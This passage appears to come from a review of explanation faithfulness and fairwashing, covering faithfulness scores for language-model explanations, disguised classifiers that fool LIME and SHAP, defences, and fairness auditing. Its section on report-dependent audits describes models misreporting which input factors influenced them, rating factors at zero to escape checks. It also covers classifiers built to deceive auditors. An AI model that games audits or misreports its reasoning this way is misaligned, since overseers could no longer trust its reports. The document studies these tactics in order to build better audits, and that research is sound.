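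| Score | Fact checking | Analogies | Counting objects | Several-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Answering | 0.75, 0.42 | 0.50, 0.30 | 0.47, 0.29 | 0.49, 0.47 |
| Filler Token | 0.82, 0.28 | 0.55, 0.55 | 0.43, 0.27 | 0.52, 0.47 |
| Adding Mistake | 0.49, 0.41 | 0.58, 0.60 | 0.58, 0.42 | 0.44, 0.55 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.56, 0.56 | 0.56, 0.51 | 0.61, 0.58 | 0.51, 0.54 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.56, 0.60 | 0.32, 0.94 | 0.54, 0.51 | 0.49, 0.54 |

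No score beat chance on every task with every model. Paraphrasing was the most dependable, but it significantly beat chance in only five of its eight tests, and never by much. On fact checking, Filler Token identified the faithful explanation 82% of the time for one model and 28% for the other. None of the scores significantly beat chance on the multi-step questions, although with 200 examples a score would have needed about 0.57 to reach significance.

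Zaman and Srivastava also tested two scores for explanations written after the answer. The counterfactual test had a diagnosticity of 0.000 everywhere because of ties. It only passes or fails an explanation, so both members of a pair often get the same result, which the formula counts as a failure. Versions of the other scores that recorded only whether the answer changed also scored very low. For example, Early Answering fell from 0.75 to 0.03 on fact checking with Qwen.

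The results depend on whether the edits worked. In most experiments, the researchers edited a model by putting the new facts in its prompt. They then checked whether each edited model assigned a higher probability to the supposedly faithful explanation than to the unfaithful one. The models nearly always did so on the fact-checking task, but they did so for fewer than half of the analogy pairs, where the edits contradicted well-known facts about capital cities. CC-SHAP's 0.94 on analogies is therefore weak evidence in its favour. The researchers also wrote most of the explanations. When the models wrote them instead, the scores ranked similarly but had lower diagnosticity.

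These findings make the FaithMATE gains harder to interpret. Early Answering and Filler Token improved most readily when Sun and colleagues trained on other scores, yet for Gemma the unfaithful explanation usually did better on both. Paraphrasing was the most dependable of the five scores here, and it was the one that worsened in every merged model. The two studies used different questions and mostly different models, so this comparison is suggestive at best. Still, agreement between two scores is little evidence of faithfulness if neither reliably distinguishes faithful explanations from unfaithful ones.

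### Audits that depend on what the model reports

A model that knows how its explanation will be checked may have a reason to misreport, even if the score is sound. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, study a model that rates how much each part of its input influenced its answer, from 0 to 1. An auditor checks some of these ratings by replacing the relevant part several times and counting how often the answer changes. The penalty is the squared gap between the rating and that observed share, and on average it is

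$$\mathbb E\bigl[(p-\hat D)^2\bigr]=(p-\Delta)^2+\frac{\Delta(1-\Delta)}{n}$$

where $p$ is the rating, $\hat D$ the observed share, $\Delta$ the true probability that the answer changes, and $n$ the number of replacements. The last term is sampling noise, which the model cannot avoid by being honest.

If the auditor chooses what to check without looking at the ratings, honest ratings give the lowest expected penalty. If the auditor instead checks only factors rated as important, which seems natural with a limited budget, a model can avoid the penalty by rating every factor at 0. Suppose two factors each have a true influence of 0.5, and the auditor can check one of them using three replacements. Honest ratings give an expected penalty of 0.25/3, or about 0.083. Rating both factors at 0 gives no penalty, because neither is checked. Under a random check, the same false ratings would give an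 expected penalty of 0.25 + 0.083, or about 0.333.

Zhang and colleagues confirmed this with a simulated agent that chose the best report for each rule, using influences measured on 4,000 cases. When audits depended on the ratings, the agent wrongly reported 36.9% of factors as having no influence. A bonus for each factor reported and checked instead led it to exaggerate the influence of factors that did not matter. When audits did not depend on the ratings, every report was truthful.

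They recommend reserving part of the audit budget for checks that do not depend on the report. Reserving 10% made about 98% of the simulated reports truthful, without increasing the total number of checks. Two other scoring rules gave the same result.

However, the right size for the reserve depends on the case. In the example with two factors, by the paper's formula, hiding both remains the better strategy until the reserve reaches 25%. If each factor had an influence of only 0.2, the reserve would have to exceed 57%. Using ten replacements per factor instead of three lowers the 25% threshold to 9%. The 10% figure probably worked because many factors in the test questions either nearly always or almost never changed the answer, which leaves little noise. The theorem covers only the choice between honesty and hiding everything, so the evidence on partial distortions comes from the simulations.

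Evidence from real language models is weaker. Five commercial models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families chose from a menu of possible reports. When the menu listed the expected reward for each report, they nearly always chose reports that hid their factors under the first rule and truthful reports under the second. The instructions told them to pick the highest reward shown, so this mostly tests whether a model can find the largest number in a list. The models adapted much less when they had to work out the incentive from a description of the rule. In repeated rounds with feedback, their reports shifted in the predicted direction. Zhang and colleagues did not train the models on the score, and such training might teach them the strategy more thoroughly.

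On questions about social bias, the models often underrated the influence of identity factors such as race and gender, even without these incentives, when they were simply asked to rate each factor.

### What carries over to LIME and SHAP

In the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, which includes the FaithMATE study, Sun (2026) notes that methods like LIME and SHAP can usually explain a model without changing or retraining it. Because the method computes the attributions, the model cannot learn to write a more flattering explanation or leave a factor out. The model can influence the attributions only through its outputs on the inputs the method tries.

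A chain of thought comes before the answer and can affect it, so training can make the chain of thought more faithful by making the model follow its own reasoning. A LIME explanation is produced after the decision and does not affect it. ExpO instead made such explanations more accurate by making the model easier to approximate. The gains and failures in the FaithMATE study are therefore not estimates of how similar training would affect LIME or SHAP explanations.

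Scores for feature explanations can also be gamed. An auditor who checked only whether an explanation included every influential feature would give full marks to one that listed every feature, influential or not. Shanklin and colleagues proved that criteria for such explanations conflict with one another, so here too a gain on one score needs checking against others.

The company, rather than the model, now has the incentive to hide a factor. If an auditor examines only the features that LIME or SHAP ranks highly, a lender whose explanations give a protected attribute no weight will avoid any further test of it. The auditor should test that attribute however much weight the explanations give it.

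Zaman and Srivastava's method would also work for surrogates. In the earlier example of a model that returns a, fidelity on real cases gives the same score to the faithful surrogate "returns a" and the unfaithful "returns b", so its diagnosticity for this pair is 0. Fidelity on all four combinations of a and b gives the faithful surrogate a higher score, so its diagnosticity is 1.

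## Detecting and preventing misleading explanations

Slack and colleagues' classifiers could hide their use of race only because they could distinguish LIME's and SHAP's perturbed inputs from real data. An auditor can make those inputs more realistic, or look for signs that a classifier treats them differently. Other defences change the explanation method, the model's training or the auditor's access to the model. A defence may stop working once the company being audited learns about it, and researchers have tested only some of these defences against an opponent who knows about them.

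### Making the queries more realistic

Take again the lender whose classifier refuses real applicants if they belong to a protected group, but refuses artificial ones if they have a landline. Suppose it recognises a share $p$ of LIME's inputs as artificial and mistakes the rest for real. If group, landline and recognition are all unrelated, its average output is

$$(1-p)\times\text{group}+p\times\text{landline}$$

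LIME's coefficients are then $1-p$ for group and $p$ for landline. If the classifier recognises 90% of the inputs, group gets 0.1 and landline 0.9. If more realistic inputs reduce this to 30%, group gets 0.7 and ranks first. The order switches when $p$ passes one half, which may be why LIME failed so abruptly in Slack and colleagues' experiments.

Saito, Capel and colleagues (2020), in *Improving LIME Robustness with Smarter Locality Sampling*, replaced LIME's random noise with a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks in which one generates artificial records and the other is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The first network bases its records on the categorical values of the person whose decision LIME is explaining, so that the records resemble that person. The second can then filter out unconvincing records.

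The table shows how often LIME ranked the protected attribute first when explaining disguised classifiers. In the last column, the opponent had access to the generator when preparing the classifier.

| Dataset | Ordinary LIME | Realistic sampling | With the filter | With the filter, informed opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0% | 99.7% | 99.9% | 84.3% |
| German Credit | 0% | 61.2% | 60.8% | 28.8% |
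| Communities and Crime | 0% | 2.2% | 7.0% | 6.2% |

The defence worked very well on COMPAS, even against the informed opponent. On German Credit, that opponent cancelled more than half of the gain. It is unclear whether the opponent also accounted for the filter, so a better-prepared one might weaken the defence further.

On Communities and Crime, the protected attribute almost never ranked first. With the filter, it was among the top ten of 100 features in 84% of explanations, compared with 9% for ordinary LIME, which is about the rate expected by chance. An auditor who read only the first few features would still miss it. The dataset contains many social and economic features that probably carry information about race, and LIME may have assigned the importance to them instead. Saito and colleagues do not report how their version of LIME explained the undisguised rule, so some of the failures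 may not result from deception.

They also checked whether the new explanations were still informative about ordinary models. They took other records that matched a person on the features LIME had named, and counted how often the model gave the same prediction as for that person. The rate was 73% to 81% with the new sampling and 71% to 83% with the old.

Researchers have since proposed several other ways to choose inputs. *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception* (2021) modifies SHAP and IME, another method based on Shapley values, to use inputs from data generators fitted to the training data. It argues that reusing similar real cases would not be enough, because realistic datasets have too few cases near any one person.

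*Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) surveys three more defences. The first, Neighbourhood SHAP, draws its background data from cases similar to the applicant. The second, another version of SHAP, fills in absent features with knockoffs, artificial copies that can replace the originals without disturbing the overall pattern of the data. The third, a version of LIME, accepts rules from the user about which inputs are possible, such as "no husband is female". Comparing its explanations with ordinary LIME's can also expose a classifier that behaves differently on impossible inputs.

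All three reduced the deception in experiments, but Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, point out drawbacks. The version of LIME needs an expert to write the rules and works only with discrete data. It is unclear whether Neighbourhood SHAP's explanations are as good as ordinary SHAP's or keep the same mathematical properties.

A generator can also fail to learn what realistic cases look like. If it seldom produces young applicants with high incomes, the explanation will reveal little about how the model treats them. If it produces impossible combinations, a classifier designed to mislead may learn to recognise them. LIME also cannot measure the effect of sex if the generator copies a person's characteristics so closely that nearly all the generated records have the same sex.

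In the earlier example where a and b are always equal, a perfect generator produces only inputs in which a equals b. The model that returns a and the model that returns b agree on all of these inputs, so LIME can no longer tell the two models apart. Realistic queries therefore protect the auditor from a classifier that behaves differently on artificial inputs, but they make it harder to separate a protected attribute from its proxies.

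### Comparing answers with those for real neighbours

Carmichael and Scheirer keep the usual LIME and SHAP inputs and look for evidence that a classifier treats them differently from realistic cases. Their auditor has a separate collection of realistic cases and can submit inputs to the classifier, but sees only its final decisions and doesn't know what type of model it is.

The auditor first runs the classifier on some of these cases and records the decisions. For any new input, the method finds the nearest real cases and divides them by whether they received the same decision as the new input. If $d_{\text{same}}$ is the typical distance to neighbours with the same decision and $d_{\text{other}}$ the typical distance to the rest, the input's score is

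$$s=\frac{d_{\text{other}}}{d_{\text{other}}+d_{\text{same}}}$$

Suppose an input's refused neighbours are at a distance of 1 and its approved neighbours at a distance of 3. The score is 3/4 if the classifier refuses the input and 1/4 if it approves it. The lower score means that the classifier has departed from its decisions on the most similar real cases. The lender's classifier would do this with an artificial applicant who belongs to the group but has no landline, approving her although it refuses real applicants like her.

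The auditor then scores a second set of real cases and the perturbed versions that LIME or SHAP makes of them. Carmichael and Scheirer compare the two sets of scores by the area between their cumulative distribution curves. Because the scores lie between 0 and 1, this area equals the average score of the real cases minus that of the perturbed ones. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the method flags the classifier as deceptive.

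The tests used classifiers like those of Slack and colleagues, on the same three datasets. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is for disguises that used one harmless feature and the second is for disguises that used two.

| Dataset | LIME, undisguised | LIME, disguised | SHAP, undisguised | SHAP, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.11 | 0.30, 0.30 | −0.02 | 0.20, 0.25 |
| German Credit | 0.07 | 0.18 | −0.05 | 0.12 |
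| Communities and Crime | 0.09 | 0.12, 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.13, 0.12 |

For SHAP, any threshold between 0.00 and 0.12 caught every disguised classifier without a false alarm. For LIME, only thresholds between 0.11 and 0.12 did. An auditor would have to choose the threshold without knowing which classifiers were disguised, and could easily miss such a narrow range. LIME's perturbed inputs are less realistic than SHAP's, so even an undisguised classifier's predictions on them agree less with its predictions on nearby real data.

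The experiments also included only three undisguised classifiers for each explanation method, all following simple rules. An undisguised neural network might behave erratically on impossible inputs and be wrongly flagged, and the experiments don't establish how often this would happen in practice.

The method needs little data. On COMPAS, its scores were almost as accurate when it used only 10% of the available cases as a reference. About 1,000 perturbed inputs in total were enough for a fairly consistent result.

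These experiments also give new evidence on how much a company must change its decisions to mislead SHAP. The disguised classifiers agreed with the original rule on 97% to 99% of real cases in Communities and Crime, far more than the 75% that Slack and colleagues reported. Agreement was 91% to 93% on COMPAS, about the same as theirs, and 83% on German Credit. Checking for a low agreement rate is therefore not a dependable way to detect a disguised classifier.

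### Recovering the hidden feature

The same scores can help repair an explanation. Carmichael and Scheirer discard perturbed inputs with abnormally low scores, generate replacements until enough remain, then compute the LIME or SHAP explanation as usual. On COMPAS, this revealed that race was an important factor in the disguised classifiers' decisions.

They measured the recovery with a rank correlation that is higher when an explanation ranks the features the classifier really uses above the others. For LIME on COMPAS, the undisguised classifier scored 0.31, and the repair raised the scores of the two disguised classifiers from 0.23 to 0.30 and from 0.10 to 0.31. For SHAP on German Credit, the repair raised the score from 0.12 to 0.27, compared with 0.24 for the undisguised classifier without the repair.

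They also report that the repaired attributions differed from the undisguised classifier's by a mean squared error of at most 0.05. This is weak evidence, and less convincing than the rank correlations, because the average includes many features with attributions near zero. LIME's explanation for the COMPAS defendant in Slack and colleagues' paper was completely misleading, since it gave all of race's weight to an invented feature. With ten features, its error would still be only about 0.035.

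Carmichael and Scheirer assume that the company does not know which explanation method the auditor will use or when the audit will happen. They did not test their detector against a classifier designed to evade it, or against one that misleads only occasionally, which they acknowledge can be difficult to catch. They recommend spreading out the queries so that the company does not suspect an audit, though querying a commercial model many times may be expensive.

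The method also targets one kind of deception, where a classifier treats artificial inputs differently from similar real ones. Dimanov and colleagues' networks gave a protected attribute little weight without using separate rules for real and artificial inputs, so there is no clear reason the detector would flag them.

### Testing the explanation itself

An auditor can also test whether the features in an explanation predict the classifier's decisions on real cases. Rawal and colleagues tried this on their ten rebuilt classifiers, and the correct explanation always scored higher than the misleading ones on their measure. An invented feature unrelated to race barely helps predict decisions based on race. The test would be less helpful if the feature in the misleading explanation were a close proxy for race, because it could predict the decisions almost as well as race itself.

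*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) describes a check for surrogates that compares their fidelity between groups. A large difference may indicate fairwashing, though fidelity will differ somewhat between groups for any imperfect surrogate.

In the earlier lending examples, the check would raise suspicion about the surrogate that closes a 13-point gap in approval rates by approving an extra 13% of women, because its fidelity is 100% for men but only 87% for women. The other surrogate more than halves the apparent gap by changing the decisions for only three of 100 men and four of 100 women. The check would find almost nothing there, because fidelity is 97% for men and 96% for women. According to the 2026 paper, no detection method can completely eliminate fairwashing.

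### Combining LIME and SHAP

The classifiers that Slack and colleagues built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, so using both methods should make deception harder. Chauhan and colleagues tested a combination called SHLIME, which multiplies each feature's LIME coefficient by its SHAP attribution.

One experiment varied how accurately a disguised COMPAS classifier recognised artificial inputs, measured by its F1 score, which is 1 when it makes no mistakes. SHAP's explanations began to fail at an F1 score of about 0.5. LIME's failed abruptly somewhere between 0.7 and 0.75. SHLIME's accuracy stayed above 0.8 until the F1 score reached about 0.75, then declined more gradually.

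SHLIME therefore failed at about the same point as LIME, but less suddenly. The study covers one dataset and reports detailed results for only one way of combining the methods. Chauhan and colleagues did not build a classifier to fool SHLIME, and say that this prevents a fair comparison with LIME and SHAP. They also did not test whether SHLIME explains ordinary models well.

Multiplying the two attributions has a serious weakness, because a company would have to fool only one method completely. If LIME gives race a coefficient of zero, the product is zero however much weight SHAP gives it. The product's sign can also mislead, because two negative attributions give a positive product. An auditor who read the two explanations side by side would avoid both problems.

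Baniecki and Biecek describe a similar defence for images that averages explanations from several methods. It worked when an attacker had altered an image to change one method's explanation. An attacker who knew which methods the defender averaged could try to influence them all.

### Keeping only the directions in which the data vary

Anders and colleagues proposed a defence against the manipulation of gradient explanations. Called tangent-space projection, it removes the part of an explanation that points in directions that leave the data:

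$$\hat h(x)=P\,h(x)$$

Here $h(x)$ is the original explanation and $P$ projects it onto the directions in which realistic inputs vary near $x$. In the example where a and b are always equal, projecting the two models' gradients, (1,0) and (0,1), onto the line $a=b$ gives (0.5, 0.5) for both.

Anders and colleagues also tried the projection on a simple credit model with a weight of 0.9 on gender and 0.1 on income. They added the applicant's tax, which was always 40% of income, and built a second model that made the same decisions, but its explanations made the financial features look far more important than gender. Because income and tax can vary only together, projecting either model's gradient gives about 0.90 for gender, 0.09 for income and 0.03 for tax. Gender is again clearly the most important feature, but tax now has a small attribution even in the original model, which did not use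 it.

In practice, the defender has to estimate $P$. One way is to find an input's nearest neighbours in the training data and fit a flat surface through them. This requires many similar examples, and it worked for small images of digits and clothing. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the researchers instead used an autoencoder, a network trained to compress images and reconstruct them, to estimate how realistic images vary. This took about 48 hours on four graphics processors.

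They also tested an opponent who knew about the projection and trained a model to manipulate the projected explanations directly. On the clothing images, the projected explanations were much harder to manipulate than ordinary ones. This is expected in theory, because the outputs on real data determine the gradient along the data. If the estimate of $P$ is accurate, an opponent cannot change the projected explanation without changing those outputs.

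The defence covers gradient and propagation methods, not LIME or SHAP. It also cannot reveal a lender's use of a yes/no attribute if the score is flat around each of the two values, because the gradient for that attribute is already zero before the projection.

### Training the model to resist altered inputs

Even when the developer is honest, an outsider may change an image too slightly for people to notice but enough to alter the model's prediction, its explanation or both. Noppel (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments*, tested whether training can protect against this.

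Ordinary adversarial training generates such altered images during training and teaches the model to classify them correctly. Explanation-aware adversarial training also penalises changes in the explanation. One version minimises

$$\text{prediction error on }\tilde x+\lambda\,d\bigl(h_\theta(\tilde x),h_{\text{orig}}(x)\bigr)$$

where $x$ is the original image, $\tilde x$ the altered one, $h_\theta$ the explanation from the model in training, and $h_{\text{orig}}$ the explanation from the model before this training began. The function $d$ measures the difference between the two explanations, and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts. Comparing with the original explanation is important, because otherwise a model could do well by giving every image the same explanation. However, if the original explanation was misleading, this training helps to preserve it.

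The experiments used CIFAR-10 and Grad-CAM, a method that produces a heatmap of the image regions important to a prediction. Without a defence, the model correctly classified none of the images that the opponent had altered to change its predictions. With explanation-aware training, it correctly classified at least 25% of them, but its accuracy on unaltered images fell by about 5 to 21 percentage points. In Noppel's summary, the success rate of attempts to produce a chosen heatmap fell from 100% to approximately 0%. To decide what counted as success, seven people judged whether example heatmaps were close enough to the target.

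When the attacker changed the heatmap but not the prediction, two of the four explanation-aware methods failed in at least 98% of cases, even though the models had been trained against such attacks. All three ordinary methods reduced the success rate to 0%.

Ordinary adversarial training generally protected explanations at least as well as explanation-aware adversarial training, and each round took about a sixth of the time. Noppel concludes that the extra effort of explanation-aware training currently has little or no benefit, and says the reasons remain unclear.

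Protection transferred well between target heatmaps. Models trained against attempts to highlight the left half of an image also resisted attempts to highlight the right half, and vice versa. Protection transferred less reliably between types of attack. Models trained only against changes to the explanation classified at most 15% of images correctly when an attacker tried to change both the explanation and the prediction.

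In these tests, Noppel gave the attacker full access to each defended model and adjusted the attack to it. But the main results cover one image dataset, one model design and one explanation method. They also depend on the developer wanting accurate explanations, and a company trying to conceal discrimination has no reason to train its model this way.

Baniecki and Biecek report that some other methods can guarantee that no misleading explanation exists within a stated range of changes to the input or to the model's parameters. Such a guarantee is stronger than resistance to the attacks researchers have tried. But Noppel shows that guarantees for individual inputs do not necessarily extend to all inputs.

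### Giving the auditor more access

All these defences are harder to use when the auditor can see only what the company chooses to provide. Baniecki and Biecek describe research on a remote service that explains its own decisions, where the company can invent a harmless surrogate model and explain that instead of the real one. In theory, asking for more explanations cannot prevent this. In experiments, users could detect the deception, but only with an impractically large number of queries.

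Letting the auditor run LIME or SHAP on the model is an improvement, because the company can no longer write the explanations itself, but it is still not enough against Slack and colleagues' classifiers. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* cites a 2022 proof that fairwashing remains possible even when a model's predictions are public, if the auditor relies on post hoc explanations and does not inspect the model directly.

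Inspecting a simple classifier could quickly reveal separate rules for real and artificial inputs. Inspection would reveal much less about a large neural network, because its millions of parameters do not directly show which features it uses. Realistic cases that the company did not supply would still help, because both the neighbour test and a realistic generator depend on them.

How much the company knows about the audit also affects how easily it can mislead the auditor. In Saito and colleagues' work, the opponent did much better on German Credit after gaining access to the auditor's generator. Noppel notes that a defender can choose explanation methods at random, which forces an opponent to prepare for several at once. An auditor could publish the list of possible methods and keep only the choice secret until the audit begins.

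## What an explanation can prove about fairness and responsibility

A lender might offer a LIME or SHAP result as evidence that a refusal was based on certain reasons, that the model did not use a protected attribute, that the model treats groups fairly, or that the lender acted responsibly. These attributions describe how a model responds to its inputs. They don't include outcomes for different groups or a record of how the lender chose the model, so they are much weaker evidence of fair treatment or responsible conduct than of the reasons for a decision.

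### The reasons for one decision

An explanation is most useful when it leads to a prediction that someone can check. Suppose SHAP attributes most of a loan refusal to a past default, and the applicant can show that the default belongs to somebody else. The lender can delete the entry and run the model again. If the model now approves her, the second run proves that the default was decisive given the rest of her record. The SHAP values only helped the lender choose which entry to test first.

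An honest developer often needs an explanation only to suggest what to check. LIME's explanation of the newsgroup classifier could lead a developer to look for the word "Posting" in the training data without being exactly right. She has the model and the data to check the lead, and a false one wastes an hour. An auditor who depends on a company's explanation needs it to be right even when the company would prefer it to be wrong. The experiments that made LIME and SHAP give misleading explanations are therefore a serious objection to using explanations as proof, but a weak one to using them for debugging.

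LIME and SHAP explain a model's output, which may not be the whole decision. If a lender refuses everyone who has lived at their address for less than a year, whatever score the model gives them, even a perfectly faithful explanation of the score will omit the reason they were refused.

### Whether the model used a protected attribute

A high attribution for a protected attribute is a reason to investigate, but it is not proof of unfairness. Conditional SHAP can give a high attribution to a feature the model never uses, and marginal SHAP can give one to a feature that affects the output only for impossible inputs. An auditor can check whether the attribute is among the model's inputs and whether changing its value in real applicants' data changes the output.

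A low attribution does not clear the model. How much it should reassure an auditor depends on how often a model that uses the attribute would also produce a low one. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that a lender's model uses sex. Suppose also that models that ignore sex give it a low attribution 95% of the time, while models that use it do so 10% of the time. After seeing a low attribution, she should reduce her estimate to about 4%:

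$$\frac{0.3\times0.1}{0.3\times0.1+0.7\times0.95}\approx0.04$$

Now suppose the lender can also make sex receive a low attribution 95% of the time in models that use it. Her estimate should then stay at 30%, because a low attribution is equally likely whether or not the model uses sex. These figures are invented, but Slack and colleagues built classifiers that hid their use of race from LIME in every COMPAS test case. Even if an attribution of zero were correct, the model could still be unfair through proxy features.

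The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* wrongly credits Anders and colleagues with proving the stronger claim that no axiomatic post hoc method can reliably tell fair models from unfair ones. Their theorem, described earlier, concerns gradient and propagation methods, not LIME or SHAP, and does not mention fairness. Their paper also proposes explanations that resist the manipulation, which would be odd if it had shown every method to be unreliable.

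The survey's own proposition is that, for any explanation method that sees only a model's inputs and outputs, some fair model and some unfair model will have the same explanations. The proof sketch relies on a model that is unfair to real people but behaves fairly on the auditor's queries, which assumes that the auditor never queries realistic cases. The definition of fairness is also a problem, because it requires only that people who differ only in their group receive the same distribution of explanations. Under this definition, two models that have the same explanation for every person must be either both fair or both unfair.

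The experiments on LIME and SHAP support the weaker conclusion that a harmless-looking explanation does not guarantee a fair model. They do not show whether other tests that use only inputs and outputs could reveal the bias.

### Whether the model treats groups fairly

Fair treatment of groups is partly a matter of outcomes, and an auditor can count those directly. For group $g$, the two most common rates are

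$$p_g=\Pr(\text{approved}\mid g),\qquad q_g=\Pr(\text{approved}\mid g,\ \text{would repay})$$

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, compares $p_g$ between groups, while equal opportunity compares $q_g$. Some rules use a ratio instead of a difference. The earlier lender approved 30% of men and 17% of women, so its ratio is 17/30, or 0.57. New York City requires audits of automated hiring tools to report this ratio, and US federal guidelines on hiring treat a ratio below four-fifths as a sign of adverse impact.

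Calculating $p_g$ requires only decisions and group membership, not a surrogate or background data. Calculating $q_g$ is harder, because nobody observes whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Group membership can also be hard to get. Outside mortgage lending, US lenders generally may not ask for an applicant's race. In the EU, a 2026 amendment to the AI Act lets developers process sensitive data such as race to detect and correct bias, if other data would not be enough. It also bars them from giving other parties access to that data, so an outside auditor may need another source.

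SHAP can still help after an auditor finds a gap between groups. If every applicant's explanation uses the same background data, the differences between the groups' average attributions add up to the difference in their average scores. Suppose 70% of the protected group and 50% of everyone else are low earners, and the refusal score is 0.6 × low income + 0.4 × protected group, where each variable is 1 if it applies and 0 if not. The average scores differ by 0.52, of which income accounts for 0.12 and group for 0.40. The auditor can use this breakdown to decide which inputs to investigate, but the gap in approvals also depends on the score threshold.

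#### How many decisions an auditor needs

Auditors often have to pay for each query or face a limit on the number. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, developed a test that looks at decisions one at a time and stops once the evidence is strong enough. The regulator first sets a tolerance $\delta$ for the gap. After $t$ decisions, the auditor calculates

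$$\Lambda_t=\log\frac{\max_{|p_a-p_b|>\delta}L_t(p_a,p_b)}{\max_{|p_a-p_b|\le\delta}L_t(p_a,p_b)}$$

where $L_t$ is the probability of the observed decisions if the groups' true approval rates were $p_a$ and $p_b$. (Strictly, each maximum is a least upper bound.) The formula compares the best-fitting rates that break the limit with the best-fitting rates that respect it. A large positive value indicates a violation, a large negative one indicates compliance, and anything in between means the auditor should keep going until she runs out of queries.

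Suppose the limit is 10 points. The table shows how strongly different results favour a violation.

| Decisions seen per group | Approval rates | $\Lambda$ | How much better a violation fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% and 40% | 1.0 | 2.8 times |
| 1,000 | 60% and 40% | 10.2 | about 27,000 times |
| 1,000 | 56% and 44% | 0.4 | 1.5 times |

The last lender is 2 points over the limit, but 2,000 decisions provide almost no evidence of whether it complies. Pitsiorlas and colleagues found that audits of models near the limit were also often inconclusive on benchmark datasets. Testing equal opportunity took more decisions than testing demographic parity, because equal opportunity uses only people whose true outcome was favourable.

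They also tested whether auditors do better with access to the model's scores. Scores sometimes greatly reduced the number of queries needed to audit demographic parity, but did not reliably do so for equal opportunity. The score-based test also measures something slightly different, because it compares average scores rather than approval rates. If the two applicants in one group score 0.9 and 0.1 and the two in another both score 0.5, the averages are equal, but a threshold of 0.6 approves half of the first group and nobody in the second.

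The test has no guaranteed error rate, because its stopping thresholds are practical choices. Its result also applies only to the cases the auditor used, which may not resemble the lender's future customers.

#### When the company does not cooperate

These calculations assume that the model gives an auditor the same answers it gives customers. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) drops that assumption. Its auditor chooses informative cases from a pool to learn how the model treats one group compared with another. The auditor does not reconstruct the whole model, which makes it harder for them to copy a commercial product. The method also identifies the kinds of cases where the disparity is largest, which a single approval rate would not show.

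In Ajarra and Basu's analysis, the company can watch the auditor's estimate and start falsifying answers when the estimate looks bad. They prove that a version of their method still works if the chance of falsifying each comparison stays below one half, though it needs more queries. The limit makes sense for yes/no comparisons, since an answer that is false half the time carries no information.

The limit also excludes the simplest deception, in which a company answers every query with a fair model but uses an unfair one for customers. Such a company would falsify the revealing comparisons every time. An auditor cannot expose this by asking more questions if the fair model's answers are consistent and the auditor has nothing else to compare them with.

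The best remedy is to use decisions the company has already made about real customers. The auditor can compare the company's records with refusal letters that applicants kept, or rerun past applications to see whether the model reproduces the original decisions. The company could still falsify its records, but it would have to lie about particular facts that customers might be able to disprove.

Supporters of outcome testing have a strong case when the auditor has this access. A gap in approval rates does not depend on an attribution method, so the company cannot change it by choosing a more favourable explanation. But a gap does not show what caused it or whether it is lawful, and individuals can be judged unfairly even when the rates are equal.

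### Whether the developer acted responsibly

A lender that chooses the background data for an explanation can change the explanation without changing the model. Under marginal SHAP, the attribution for group in the earlier lending model is 0.4 × (1 − the share of group members in the background data). Comparing the applicant with everyone gives 0.2 if half of them are members. Comparing her only with other members gives zero, and that comparison is reasonable if the question is why the lender refused her and not them. *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2022) showed that a dishonest choice of background samples can reduce the importance SHAP assigns to a sensitive feature while escaping detection.

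An explanation also depends on its settings and the input columns. In the earlier example, LIME omitted group because it was limited to one feature, and adding redundant columns can dilute an attribution under conditional SHAP. An explanation is better evidence when the auditor chooses the settings and columns, or when the lender commits to them before seeing any results. At a minimum, the lender should disclose them and any others it tried.

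#### Cherry-picked models

The lender usually also chooses the model. In *Adversarial Multiplicity*, Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026) studied how someone could use that choice to get a particular decision. Many models can predict about equally well while disagreeing about individuals. A party to a dispute could search for an accurate model that favours its side ("soft manipulation") or edit a trained model's parameters ("hard manipulation").

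Their theorem on editing covers models of the form

$$f(x)=\psi\bigl(\theta^\top\phi(x)\bigr)$$

where $\phi(x)$ is the model's internal representation of a person, $\theta$ is a list of adjustable weights, and $\psi$ is an increasing function. This includes many neural networks and collections of decision trees. Take the people whose predictions an assessor will score. An edit to $\theta$ can change any one of their predictions to any value $\psi$ can produce, without changing the others, if and only if their distinct representations are linearly independent. People with identical representations must change together.

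Linear independence means that no person's representation is a weighted sum of the others'. If Anna's were the sum of Ben's and Clara's, her raw score would always be the sum of theirs, so changing her score would mean changing at least one of theirs. A model therefore needs at least as many adjustable weights as there are distinct representations. A scorecard with 20 weights could not meet this condition for 1,000 different applicants, but large models often can.

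Chou and colleagues tested this on COMPAS, Adult, German Credit and HELOC, a dataset of applicants for home-equity credit. They found that, with one exception, an edit could reverse any validation decision while keeping a standard measure of prediction error within 1% of the best model's. The edited models might still be conspicuous. The starting model for COMPAS had 24,000 trees for a dataset of 5,278 defendants. The theorem's guarantee covers only the scored predictions, so an edit could also affect new applicants in ways an auditor might notice.

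Searching for a favourable model had smaller effects but is easier to defend. The researchers trained more than 2,000 candidate models per dataset and counted the people whose decision was reversed by at least one sufficiently accurate model.

| Dataset | People tested | Reversible, one accuracy measure | Reversible, with extra checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 1,899 | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| COMPAS | 563 | 38.4% | 22.9% |
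| Adult | 9,761 | 4.6% | 3.4% |
| German Credit | 200 | 48.5% | 35.0% |

These models also had to be within 1% of the best model. No single model reversed all the decisions counted in a table row, since different people could need different models. For the three datasets that recorded groups, the extra checks included the ratio of favourable decisions between groups. A model can therefore pass a test of group outcomes even if the lender chose it to refuse one particular person.

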